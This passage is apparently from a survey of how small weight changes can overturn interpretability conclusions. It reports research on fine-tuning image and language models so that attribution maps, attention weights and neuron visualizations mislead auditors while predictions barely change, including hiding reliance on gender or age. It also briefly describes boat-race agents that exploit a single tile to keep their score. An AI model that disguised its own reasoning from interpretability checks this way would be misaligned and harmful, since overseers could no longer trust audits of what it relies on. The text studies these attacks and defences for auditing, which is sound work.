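Most networks are too complicated to solve exactly, so one has to search for a weight change that flips the conclusion. Anders and colleagues train the manipulated model to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the original model's, plus the squared difference between its explanations and a chosen target. Neither term penalises large weight changes, so a search for the radius should add a penalty on ‖Δ‖². It should also stop as soon as the conclusion flips instead of aiming for a particular explanation.

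Evans and Tanner tested a penalty of this kind on predictions. They trained a five-layer network to sort points into four classes, and calculated the smallest change to one layer that would move a chosen point's output just past its class boundary. They then searched for a change that would flip the class, using penalties of different strengths.

| Layer changed | Calculated minimum | Search with weak penalty (1) | Search with stronger penalty (100) |
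|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | no flip |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | no flip |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | no flip |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406 | 0.112 |

Every successful search found a change larger than the calculated minimum. With the weak penalty, the change to the fifth layer was nearly four times the minimum. With the stronger penalty, the search came within 7% of the minimum in two layers and failed in the other three. With a penalty of 200, it failed in all five, so someone who tried only the strongest penalty might have concluded that the prediction was secure.

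A successful search gives only an upper bound on the radius. Running more searches and keeping the smallest successful change can lower this bound but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues do this for each image with many different input attacks on a classifier, because no single attack is best for every image and model.

The smallest change found can depend heavily on how good the search is. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found input changes that averaged 0.19% of the size of the image. An earlier single-step method needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much. The result also depends on which weights the search may change. In another of Evans and Tanner's experiments, on a ten-layer network, the total change needed to alter a prediction shrank as they allowed more layers to change together. A search confined to one layer still gives a valid upper bound, but that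 bound may be much too high.

The first-order formula is a sensible starting point for a search, but its estimate can be too large or too small. Suppose that moving a distance t in some direction changes the margin to 1 − 0.1t − t². The margin initially falls at a rate of 0.1, so the formula gives a radius of 10, but the margin reaches zero at about t = 0.95. If the margin were e^(−t) instead, the formula would give a radius of 1, although the margin never reaches zero. For this reason, Evans and Tanner describe a similar approximation for large language models as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

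Curvature affects the outputs too. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers computes w₁ × w₂ × x. If both weights start at 1, raising the first by t and lowering the second by t leaves the output unchanged to first order, but the product becomes 1 − t². The output is therefore 1% too low at t = 0.1 and 25% too low at t = 0.5. The error arises because the pairs of weights that preserve the output lie on a curve, and a step in a straight line moves off it.

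A better search takes short steps and recalculates after each one, like the slower method that passed all the regression tests by Huang and colleagues. Hessian Null Space Continuation, the method of Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, applies this idea to weights. It takes a small step in a direction that barely affects the outputs, then a few steps of ordinary training to restore the original outputs. If the outputs are still too far from the originals, it recalculates which directions barely affect them. Users can steer the method towards any goal that changes smoothly with the weights, so a conclusion margin would work, although the published experiments did not use one.

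They did steer it to make the 22-million-weight classifier's internal representations as different as possible from the original ones. After a change of only 1.3% in the weights, the representations resembled the original ones less than those of seven other trained models or even an untrained network did. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. This shows that a small weight change can greatly change what happens inside a network, though not that any particular interpretability conclusion would flip.

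When a search succeeds, the weight change it finds must also be checked on inputs that the search did not use. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues caution that their method preserves outputs only approximately and only on a limited set of inputs. They applied it to small networks trained to remember a few bits of information. The altered networks still solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy, but one gradually lost the stored bits when it had to hold them for longer than usual.

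The choice of what to preserve can matter even more. The same researchers trained ten agents to make progress around a track in a simulated boat race. They then changed the agents' weights while preserving a different score, which rewards a boat for entering marked tiles in the right direction. Three of the ten altered agents stopped going round the track and collected points by moving on and off a single tile. They did as well as before on the preserved score, so they would have stayed within a behaviour budget based on it.

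## How little must change to alter an attribution map?

Fine-tuning can redirect most of an image classifier's heatmaps while lowering its accuracy by a point or two. Researchers have also attached a second network to a language model and changed which word ranks first in the attribution map for almost every sentence, while leaving at least 98% of the predictions the same. The experiments in this section date from 2019 to 2023 and used networks far smaller than today's. They show how tight a behaviour budget can be while a conclusion still flips, but they don't give an overturning radius, because none of the papers reports how far the weights moved.

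### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM scores larger patches of an image than a gradient map, which scores single pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier divides the image into a coarse grid and computes how strongly each of several hundred learned patterns appears in each cell. Grad-CAM weights each pattern by the gradient of the class score with respect to the pattern's strength, averaged over all cells. A cell's score is the weighted sum of the pattern strengths in that cell.

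Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output score. In its basic form, it divides each unit's score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a score of 1 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. Repeating this layer by layer gives every pixel a score, which is negative if the pixel counted against the prediction.

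Grad-CAM uses the gradient directly, and LRP often gives results similar to multiplying the gradient by the input. A weight change aimed at one map may therefore alter the others.

### Redirecting the heatmaps of ImageNet classifiers

Heo and colleagues fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, with four goals. They tried to make the heatmap highlight the border of every image, to lower the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and to move the heatmap's centre. They also tried to swap the two classes' heatmaps in collages of elephants and fire trucks, so that the heatmap for "elephant" would highlight the truck.

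The table gives the percentage of images on which each manipulation passed its success threshold, measured on the kind of map it targeted. The tests used 10,000 images for the first three goals and 200 collages for the swap. The swap's two figures are for the elephant and truck maps. The LRP maps come from a late layer, not from the pixels.

| Goal | Map | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
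| Highlight the border | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Highlight the border | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Lower the top pixels | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Lower the top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Move the centre | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Move the centre | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Swap elephant and truck | LRP | 94.5 / 95.0 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Swap elephant and truck | Grad-CAM | 1.0 / 70.0 | 76.0 / 87.5 | 4.0 / 0 |

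These percentages depend on what counts as success. Moving the centre counted as a success if the heatmap shifted by about a tenth of the image's diagonal, and a heatmap can shift that far and still cover the animal. The threshold for the swap was much stricter. The swap failed almost completely on DenseNet121, but Heo and colleagues note that some of the heatmaps changed visibly and that their threshold may have been too conservative. DenseNet121 may therefore be no safer than the other two networks.

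Heo and colleagues put the accuracy loss at around 2 points for the top prediction and 1 point for top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five likeliest. Their results for all 24 manipulated models average 1.6 and 0.8 points. The largest losses were 3.1 and 1.6 points, but the Grad-CAM swap on ResNet50 reduced top-prediction accuracy by only 0.2 points. A behaviour budget of a quarter of a point would therefore not have excluded a model whose map for "elephant" usually highlights a fire truck. A pixel-removal check on another of the models suggested that it still relied on much the same parts of the image as before.

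Fine-tuning a network to alter one kind of map affected other kinds unevenly. On VGG19, fine-tuning LRP to highlight the border also redirected 66.8% of the gradient maps, but only 0.8% of the Grad-CAM maps. When Heo and colleagues targeted Grad-CAM with the same goal, at most 5.8% of the LRP maps passed the threshold on any network. An auditor who compared several kinds of map would often have seen them disagree, but not always. Moving the centre of VGG19's Grad-CAM maps also moved 66.3% of its LRP maps.

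Heo and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of a manipulated ResNet50. Its accuracy fell much as the original model's did, and the false heatmaps mostly remained. The manipulation therefore doesn't depend on exact weight values, and a little noise won't expose or undo it.

Random noise is also a poor test of whether an honest conclusion is fragile. A random change of length ρ to n weights typically moves them only about ρ/√n in any given direction, including the most damaging one. ResNet50 has about 25 million weights, so to first order the noise would have to be about 5,000 times as long as the most damaging change to affect the margin as much.

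Training a network to resist input attacks did not protect its explanations either. Heo and colleagues trained a ResNet50 this way and could still redirect its Grad-CAM maps to the image border. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, was harder to manipulate. VGG19 lost about 10 percentage points of top-five accuracy before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly wrong.

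### Why so many maps fit the same predictions

Anders and colleagues explain these results with a theorem. An image with D pixels is a point in a D-dimensional space, but realistic images fill very little of it. The theorem assumes that they lie on a smooth surface with only d dimensions. Training then determines how the classifier's output changes along the surface, but not how it changes in the other D − d directions.

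By the theorem, for any classifier with bounded gradients and any target map, there is another classifier that gives exactly the same outputs everywhere on the surface and has a gradient map that differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D.

To prove this, Anders and colleagues choose coordinates in which the first d directions run along the surface. They then add a term to the classifier that is zero on the surface but has any slope they choose in the directions leading off it. In the credit example, 0.4 × income − taxes was such a term. The new gradient matches the target exactly in D − d directions and keeps its old values in the other d. If scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the squared error is at most 1 in each of those d directions, so the average over all D is at most d/D. Similar proofs cover input times gradient and a version of LRP.

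The bound is much stronger for images than for small tables. For FashionMNIST, whose clothing images have 784 pixels each, Anders and colleagues approximate the surface near each image with 30 dimensions. The theorem then gives a bound of 30/784, or about 0.04. The credit data have two free dimensions out of three, so the bound is 0.67, which guarantees very little.

Some conclusions can survive even when the average error is small. The theorem gives no control over the d directions along the surface, so this method cannot overturn a conclusion that depends only on those directions. The theorem also compares functions rather than weights, so the alternative classifier may be far from the original in weight space, or the same network design may be unable to represent it.

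Anders and colleagues therefore fine-tuned real networks on FashionMNIST, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using a picture of the number 42 as the target map. The manipulated maps reached a structural similarity of about 0.8 to this picture, on a scale where 1 means identical. In their examples, a single manipulated model produced the 42 in its gradient, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients maps. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a blank baseline to the input.

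They report an accuracy change of about 0.2 percent. This fits their results for the two simpler datasets, where no model lost more than 0.24 points, but the CIFAR-10 models lost between 0.4 and 0.9 points. The output probabilities stayed close to the originals, with a mean squared difference of around 0.001.

Anders and colleagues also tested their defence from the credit example, which they call tangent-space projection, on images. It keeps only the part of a map that lies along the data surface. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they estimated the surface near each image by fitting a flat sheet through its nearest neighbours in the training set. The original and manipulated models' projected maps looked much alike. When they trained models specifically to alter the projected maps, those maps moved much less towards the 42 than ordinary ones had, although a better search might have moved them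 further.

The defence can require a lot of computation. In CIFAR-10, even an image's nearest neighbours are too different from it to be used to estimate the surface, so Anders and colleagues had to train a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, for each class. The computation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe estimating the surface for ImageNet, whose images are much larger, as computationally demanding and difficult.

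### Hiding a sensitive feature in tabular data

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) tried to hide a network's use of gender, age, race or marital status. They trained networks normally on four personal datasets, on income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending, then retrained them with a penalty on the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the sensitive feature.

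They checked the result with six methods, including LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an example, and SHAP, which divides an output among the features according to their average contributions. Before the manipulation, gender was among the five most important features in the income data for between about 2,000 and 4,500 people, depending on the method. Afterward, that number was below 30 for every method. The manipulation therefore reversed the conclusion that gender was one of the five most important features, but gender had rarely ranked first even before the change.

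The fall in accuracy understates how much the models' behaviour changed. Across ten combinations of dataset and feature, average test accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points, but 7% to 19% of predictions changed. In the reoffending data with age as the hidden feature, accuracy fell by 3.2 points and 19% of predictions changed. Since there are only two labels, about 11% of predictions must have gone from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. An auditor whose behaviour budget allowed accuracy to fall by 5 points would have accepted this model, but one who allowed 5% of predictions to change would have rejected all ten.

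The theorem of Anders and colleagues may partly explain why some predictions changed. A table of personal data has fewer spare dimensions than an image, so there is less room to alter the gradient without altering the output. However, the experiment did not test this explanation, and a different penalty might have preserved more predictions.

Hiding a feature is also easier when it takes only two values. A gradient measures the slope at one point, so a network's output can be flat around both "male" and "female" and still be much higher for one than for the other. The manipulated models were more accurate than models that Dimanov and colleagues trained with the sensitive feature held constant, which suggests that the manipulated models still used the feature. Dimanov and colleagues write the altered network's weights as θ + δ. The length of δ would bound the radius, but they don't report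 it.

### Adding a façade to a language model

Direct fine-tuning worked less well on language models. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) report in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that it noticeably reduced accuracy in preliminary experiments. They instead left the original model unchanged and trained a small second network, which they call a façade. The façade's output is nearly the same for every label, so it has little effect on the prediction, but its gradient is very large at words they choose. Adding the two outputs gives a merged model whose predictions come mainly from the original and whose gradients come mainly from the façade.

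They tested this on BERT, a 2018 language model, using two façades. One drew attention to the first word of a text, and the other to common words such as "the" and "of". The table shows the percentage of cases in which the first word ranked as the most important, before and after they added the first-word façade. Question-answering accuracy is the share of answers that match exactly.

| Task | Accuracy | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
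|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 92.7 → 92.8 | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Inference between sentences | 90.7 → 90.5 | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Question answering | 77.0 → 77.0 | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Surgeon or physician | 95.9 → 95.5 | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |

SmoothGrad gave little protection here. The 10 points of accuracy that Heo and colleagues lost were therefore specific to one kind of manipulation on one network, and SmoothGrad does not always force such a loss.

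Integrated gradients resisted manipulation much better. Two models with the same outputs on every possible input must have the same integrated gradients, and Wang and colleagues attribute the method's resistance to this property, because the merged model behaves almost exactly like the original. The protection is weaker when two models agree only on realistic inputs, because most points on the line from the baseline to the input are not realistic. This probably explains how Anders and colleagues, and Dimanov and colleagues, altered integrated gradients. Wang and colleagues also partly succeeded by fine-tuning the original sentiment model to have smaller gradients before adding the façade. The first word then ranked highest in 47.8% of the integrated-gradients maps.

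The surgeon-or-physician task used biographies selected to make the model rely heavily on gender. Wang and colleagues reused the façade for common words from the sentiment task without retraining it, and it cut the average gradient score of a gendered pronoun from 0.017 to 0.006. Integrated gradients still revealed the pronouns, whose score rose from 0.021 to 0.023. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible.

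Weight distance has no obvious meaning in this experiment because the merged model has more weights than the original. One could define it by treating the original as a larger network whose extra weights are all zero. The distance would then be the norm of the façade's weights, which the paper doesn't give. It would also overstate the radius, because a weaker façade would often have been enough. On the sentiment task, the first word received 67.8% of the total gradient score on average, far more than it needed to rank first.

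### Diverting attention

Many language models contain an attention mechanism, which averages the words' vectors using a weight for each word, with the weights adding up to one. People often read these weights as an attribution map. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models with a penalty for attending to chosen words, such as "she" and "Mr.", that the models needed to answer accurately.

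On their own version of the surgeon-or-physician task, a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, originally placed 50.3% of its attention on gendered words. With the penalty, this fell below 0.01%, while accuracy rose from 96.4% to 96.7%. A model given text without the gendered words reached only 93.3% accuracy, so the manipulated network was almost certainly still using them.

The network could do this because it combines information from neighbouring words before the attention step. On a related task, identifying a person's gender from pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to zero after training, and the recurrent network was still right more than 99% of the time.

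A simpler model with no way to share information between words had to compensate differently. Its attention to the pronouns fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, and the vectors that represent them became much longer. They would have had to become about 124 times as long to contribute as much to the average as before, although the model only needs them to be long enough to determine the answer. This lengthening is the closest any of the studies comes to measuring a weight change. But Pruthi and colleagues applied the penalty while training each model for its task, so there was no finished model to measure a distance from.

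Small models sometimes lost much of their accuracy when trained to put little attention on the words they used. In another task, Pruthi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the review. The recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, and the simpler model did no better than guessing. BERT's accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.6%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had too few weights to predict accurately while keeping attention off the review.

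They also showed three graduate students explanations of the surgeon-or-physician predictions. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention weights, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the manipulated explanations 2.67 for capturing what drove the predictions, nearly as high as the 3.00 they gave the originals. Three students are too few for a reliable percentage, but they agreed almost perfectly.

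In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) propose ways to reduce the mixing of information between words. One is to penalise the distance between a word's original vector and the network's internal vector at the same position, so that attention to that position better reflects the word itself. They also trained adversarial models whose attention differed as much as possible from an ordinary model's. The results were hard to interpret because, without knowing which explanations are correct, they could not tell whether a different attention pattern was false or another valid explanation.

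### A retest with known answers

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, avoided this problem by building datasets in which they knew what the correct map should show. In one, the classifier had to recognise a digit on a cluttered background. In the other, they added a faint patch of noise to every chest X-ray labelled normal. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images, accuracy dropped from 100% to 0%, which showed that the classifier relied on the patch alone.

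They then repeated the manipulation of Heo and colleagues, training classifiers to produce gradient maps that highlight the top left corner of every image. Accuracy stayed the same. The table shows how well each method's map overlapped with the correct region before and after the manipulation. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.117 → 0.002 | 0.017 → 0.000 |
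| SmoothGrad | 0.252 → 0.158 | 0.045 → 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 → 0.040 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 → 0.333 | 0.528 → 0.004 |
| DiET | 0.461 → 0.454 | 0.821 → 0.631 |

The manipulation targeted only the gradient map but also damaged the others, most strikingly FullGrad, which combines gradients from every layer. FullGrad highlighted the patch in the original X-ray classifier, but the highlighting disappeared almost entirely in the manipulated one, even though FullGrad's maps had barely changed on the digits. The other three standard methods hardly highlighted the patch even in the original X-ray classifier, so the manipulation had no correct conclusion to overturn there.

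DiET, Bhalla and colleagues' proposed defence, held up best. It looks for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the network's output, then fine-tunes the network so that erasing all the other pixels makes little difference, and repeats these two steps. Starting from the manipulated classifiers, it produced networks that agreed with them on at least 97% of predictions across three datasets. But DiET also changes the weights, by a distance that Bhalla and colleagues do not report, and its map describes the new network. An auditor can apply that map to the original network only by assuming that its conclusion also holds there.

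## How little must change to alter the picture of what a neuron detects?

Researchers have replaced the picture of what a neuron detects while lowering an image classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point or less, and in one experiment without lowering it at all. The method depends on whether the picture is synthetic (generated by an optimiser) or natural (taken from a dataset). Like the studies of attribution maps, these experiments measured the loss of accuracy rather than weight distance. Some of them also added parts to the network, so there is no weight distance to measure.

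### Synthetic and natural pictures

An optimiser creates a synthetic visualization, usually by starting from random noise and adjusting the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. It often also shifts, scales or rotates the image slightly during this process to keep the result readable. A natural visualization is the set of dataset images that activate the neuron most.

Natural visualizations depend only on how the neuron responds to real images, which training shapes directly. Synthetic visualizations depend on how it responds along a path from noise to a final image unlike any photograph, and training does little to determine those responses. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell photographs from images at various stages of this path, and it was right 99.5% of the time. They also found that the final images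 usually activate a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does.

Suppose, as an invented example, that images have two pixels and the second is zero in every real image. A neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (1, 0). If the squares of the pixel values must add up to 1, the image that activates the neuron most has pixels in proportion to the weights, so the synthetic picture shows only the first pixel. Raising w₂ leaves activations on real images unchanged, but it makes the second pixel appear in the synthetic picture and become the brighter of the two once w₂ passes 1. If weight changes must preserve the activations on real images, the overturning radius for "this neuron mainly detects the first pixel" is therefore 1 when the conclusion comes from the synthetic picture. The radius is infinite if the conclusion comes from the real images that activate the neuron most, because changing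 w₂ doesn't affect which images those are.

### Adding components to the network

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualizations without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. (A unit is a single neuron, or a channel of neurons that apply the same filter across the image.) They made such a change by adding components that hardly affect how the network processes photographs but control the visualizations the optimiser produces.

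Rearranging the pictures for the whole last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7%. Each class's unit then displayed the picture of a different class. In ResNet-50, making all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same picture did not change accuracy. The same manipulation lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 63.8% in a ResNet-50 trained to resist input attacks.

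On 5,878 images of objects outside ImageNet's classes, the altered ResNet-50 also made the same prediction as the original every time, and the altered Inception-V1 did so 98.6% of the time. Both networks would therefore have stayed within even a strict behaviour budget.

These results don't give an upper bound on the overturning radius, because the altered networks have more weights than the originals, as BERT did after Wang and colleagues attached a façade to it. Any distance between the two networks would depend on how one chose to enlarge the original. The additions are also easy to find, because anyone who can generate a synthetic visualization can normally inspect the network's architecture and would notice extra parts in a standard one.

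### What a picture can establish

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmanipulated Inception-V1. If the synthetic picture for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. For ten classes, they compared the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

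The pictures' unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain this. Photographs from a dataset with none of ImageNet's classes still resembled one another much more, by the same measure, except in the last few layers. The test covered only one network and the units of its last layer, so the result may not hold for other networks.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on what anyone could infer from a perfect visualization. Suppose someone knows exactly which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, and wants to predict its activation on another image. Guessing halfway between the two extremes limits the error to half the range. The proof shows that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the visualization guarantees a smaller error.

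The proof constructs two functions with the same visualization. For example, a neuron with one input between 0 and 1 might have an activation of 0 when the input is 0 and 1 when the input is 1. In one version, the activation stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. In the other, it climbs to 1 by the time the input reaches 0.5 and stays there. Both versions have the same extremes, but when the input is 0.5, the activation is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Any prediction for that input based on the visualization is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. We therefore can't tell from the visualization whether the activation is nearer the top or the bottom of its range.

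Extra knowledge about the neuron helps less than one might expect. Knowing that its activation never falls as the input grows doesn't help, because this is true of both functions in the example. Knowing that the function is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, could at best reduce the guaranteed error from a half to a quarter of the range. Exact prediction is always possible for a constant function, or for a straight line with a single input.

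These are worst-case results. In experiments that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, people who had seen a unit's visualizations could tell better than chance which of two photographs would activate it strongly, although the experimenters had chosen photographs with extreme activations. How often trained networks resemble the counterexamples is an open question. The theorem shows that neurons with the same picture can behave differently, whereas the manipulations show that neurons with nearly the same behaviour can have different pictures. Neither result establishes how far apart the two networks' weights must be.

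### A measured trade-off

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, changed synthetic pictures by fine-tuning alone. The network's design stays the same, so the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights can be measured, although they don't report it. They fine-tune the network to keep activations on ordinary images close to their original values while changing the neuron's response in the region the optimiser passes through as it generates the picture. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how much the first goal counts.

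The version of the paper current in January 2026 reports tests of different values of α on the ResNet-50 neuron that detects wolf spiders, with a photograph of a Dalmatian as the target. The pictures are scored with CLIP, a model that measures how similar two images are or how well an image matches a phrase. The table gives averages over 100 pictures for some of the settings tested.

| α | Accuracy (%) | Similarity to target photo | Match with "dalmatian" | Match with "wolf spider" |
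|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.13 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 76.07 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 75.77 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0.64 | 75.13 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 71.52 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 52.09 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Similarity to the target rose from 0.53 to 0.69 as accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. Reducing the weight on preservation further, to α = 0.50, lowered accuracy by another 3.6 points but raised similarity by only 0.03. Below that, the pictures became less similar to the target. Bareeva and colleagues suspect that drastic changes create other peaks in the neuron's response, where the optimiser gets stuck.

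Subtracting the match with "dalmatian" from the match with "wolf spider" in the last two columns gives a rough conclusion margin, which the paper doesn't use. The margin starts at 0.06, is still 0.04 at α = 0.70 and falls to −0.08 at α = 0.64. In this series of experiments, the conclusion "the picture looks more like a wolf spider than a Dalmatian" therefore flips at an accuracy loss between 0.36 and 1.00 points. That is only an upper bound on the necessary loss. The target was also more demanding than necessary, because overturning "this neuron detects spiders" only requires the picture to stop looking like a spider.

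At α = 0.64, the neuron's activation separated wolf spiders from other images as well as before, scoring 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The pictures of ten other output neurons hardly changed, except the one for hammerhead sharks, whose similarity to the original picture fell from 0.95 to 0.82. When Bareeva and colleagues separately manipulated each of the first ten output neurons, the similarity of the neuron's picture to the Dalmatian rose from between 0.49 and 0.57 to between 0.65 and 0.72.

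Whether an attack succeeds can depend on how success is measured. An attack on ViT-L/32, an image classifier built on the transformer design that language models use, tried to change a neuron's picture from broccoli to sea lions. The picture's match with the description of the sea lions rose from 0.23 to 0.29 and overtook its match with broccoli, while the classifier lost 0.9 points of accuracy. But the picture's similarity to the target photograph fell from 0.51 to 0.50. The picture showed sea lions without resembling that particular photograph, which is enough to mislead someone who asks what the neuron detects.

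### Larger networks were easier to alter

Bareeva and colleagues also trained 16 classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and tried to make the "cat" neuron's picture show a goldfish. They adapted standard designs labelled as having 11 to 19 layers and varied the number of units per layer by a factor of eight. Each cell gives the perceptual distance between the picture and the target (lower is closer), followed by the accuracy lost in percentage points.

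| Depth | Narrowest | Twice as wide | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shallowest) | 0.17 / 50.8 | 0.08 / 23.2 | 0.04 / 10.2 | 0.03 / 4.9 |
| B | 0.10 / 45.0 | 0.07 / 37.6 | 0.04 / 5.2 | 0.02 / 3.1 |
| C | 0.08 / 38.2 | 0.03 / 10.3 | 0.04 / 4.6 | 0.04 / 2.2 |
| D (deepest) | 0.14 / 30.5 | 0.04 / 9.8 | 0.03 / 4.2 | 0.02 / 2.3 |

The smallest network lost about 51 points, yet its picture was the furthest from the goldfish. The largest lost about 2 points, and its picture was among the closest. Width had a more consistent effect than depth.

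A rough count, which is not in the paper, may explain why. Keeping ten class scores fixed on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images imposes up to 500,000 conditions on the weights. The smallest network has only about 150,000 weights, so almost any change to the picture is likely to disturb the scores. The largest has more than 15 million, so its weights can change in many directions without affecting the scores. In the first-order formula r ≈ m ÷ ‖Pa‖, the projection P then removes less of the margin's gradient a. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that a small weight change can overturn the picture, since m and a also differ between networks.

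A given limit on accuracy loss therefore protects a conclusion less in a large network than in a small one, at least in this experiment. The size of the gap is less certain because all 16 networks had the same fine-tuning settings, which put very little weight on preservation. The small networks might have lost less accuracy with settings chosen for them. Image size also matters. The manipulated pictures copied the target almost exactly for the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet they reproduced only parts of it, such as the Dalmatian's eyes and fur.

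### Replacing the photographs that activate a neuron most

Fine-tuning can also change natural visualizations, the real photographs that activate a neuron most strongly. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024) did this to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They lowered the activations of the ten images that originally ranked highest for each channel in a layer, while keeping the network's predictions close to the original ones. In another experiment, they raised the activations of goldfish photographs instead.

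The table gives averages over all channels in a layer. The rank correlation compares the order of a large set of images before and after. The last column measures how much the subject matter of the top images changed, with 0 meaning no change.

| Layer and goal | Accuracy (%) | Rank correlation | Change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, fine-tuning only | 56.5 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Layer 5, remove top images | 56.2 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
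| Layer 5, promote goldfish | 56.3 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Layer 3, remove top images | 56.1 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Layer 1, remove top images | 56.1 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

In the fifth-layer channels shown in the paper, other images replaced almost all of the original top five, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The full ranking changed less. Its rank correlation with the original was 0.53, which means that about 77% of image pairs kept their order, compared with 98% after ordinary fine-tuning.

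The first layers were much harder to alter. They detect edges, colours and textures that the rest of the network depends on, and there are few or no earlier weights to adjust. Manipulating a single channel is easier than manipulating a whole layer, and it reduced accuracy by only 0.04 points.

Unlike the synthetic manipulations, these changes necessarily alter how the neuron responds to real images. If goldfish now rank highest, the neuron does respond most to goldfish. The behaviour budget therefore has to limit changes in the network's predictions, not in the neuron's activations. If the tenth image's activation exceeds the eleventh's by g, and no activation can change by g/2 or more, the same ten images stay on top however the weights change. In a dataset of over a million images, g may be tiny, so individual images can easily swap places. A conclusion such as "the top images are mostly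 dogs" can withstand larger changes in activation.

Synthetic pictures of the same channels barely changed. In one example, the synthetic picture still suggested cats although most of the top photographs were goldfish. By this point, researchers had changed each kind of picture without much affecting the other, so comparing the two looked like a reasonable safeguard.

### Changing both, and when a cross-check fails

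*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2026) removed much of that reassurance. Its fine-tuning method, ProxPulse, changed both kinds of picture at once while reducing accuracy by less than 1%, although circuits were somewhat more robust to it. The tests covered networks ranging from AlexNet to ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201.

The 2024 preprint of the same paper reports that, for AlexNet's fifth layer, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 56.0% and nearly all the channels ended up with similar synthetic pictures. Their top photographs changed more than in the earlier experiments, with a score of 0.36, but the rank correlation was 0.75, so about 87% of image pairs kept their order. Most of each channel's behaviour survived even though both kinds of picture changed.

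In the fourth layer, the rank correlation was −0.28, so most pairs reversed their order, but accuracy fell only to 55.7%. The channels themselves had changed, so the new pictures may partly reflect what they now do. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished this case from the previous one.

ProxPulse did less well when Bareeva and colleagues tried it on ResNet-50's wolf spider neuron. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.0% with one setting and to 58.5% with another, and the picture came no closer to the Dalmatian than 0.54. Bareeva and colleagues were comparing ProxPulse with their own method, and they targeted an output neuron, while the original experiments targeted hidden layers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every neuron's picture can be changed with an accuracy loss below 1%.

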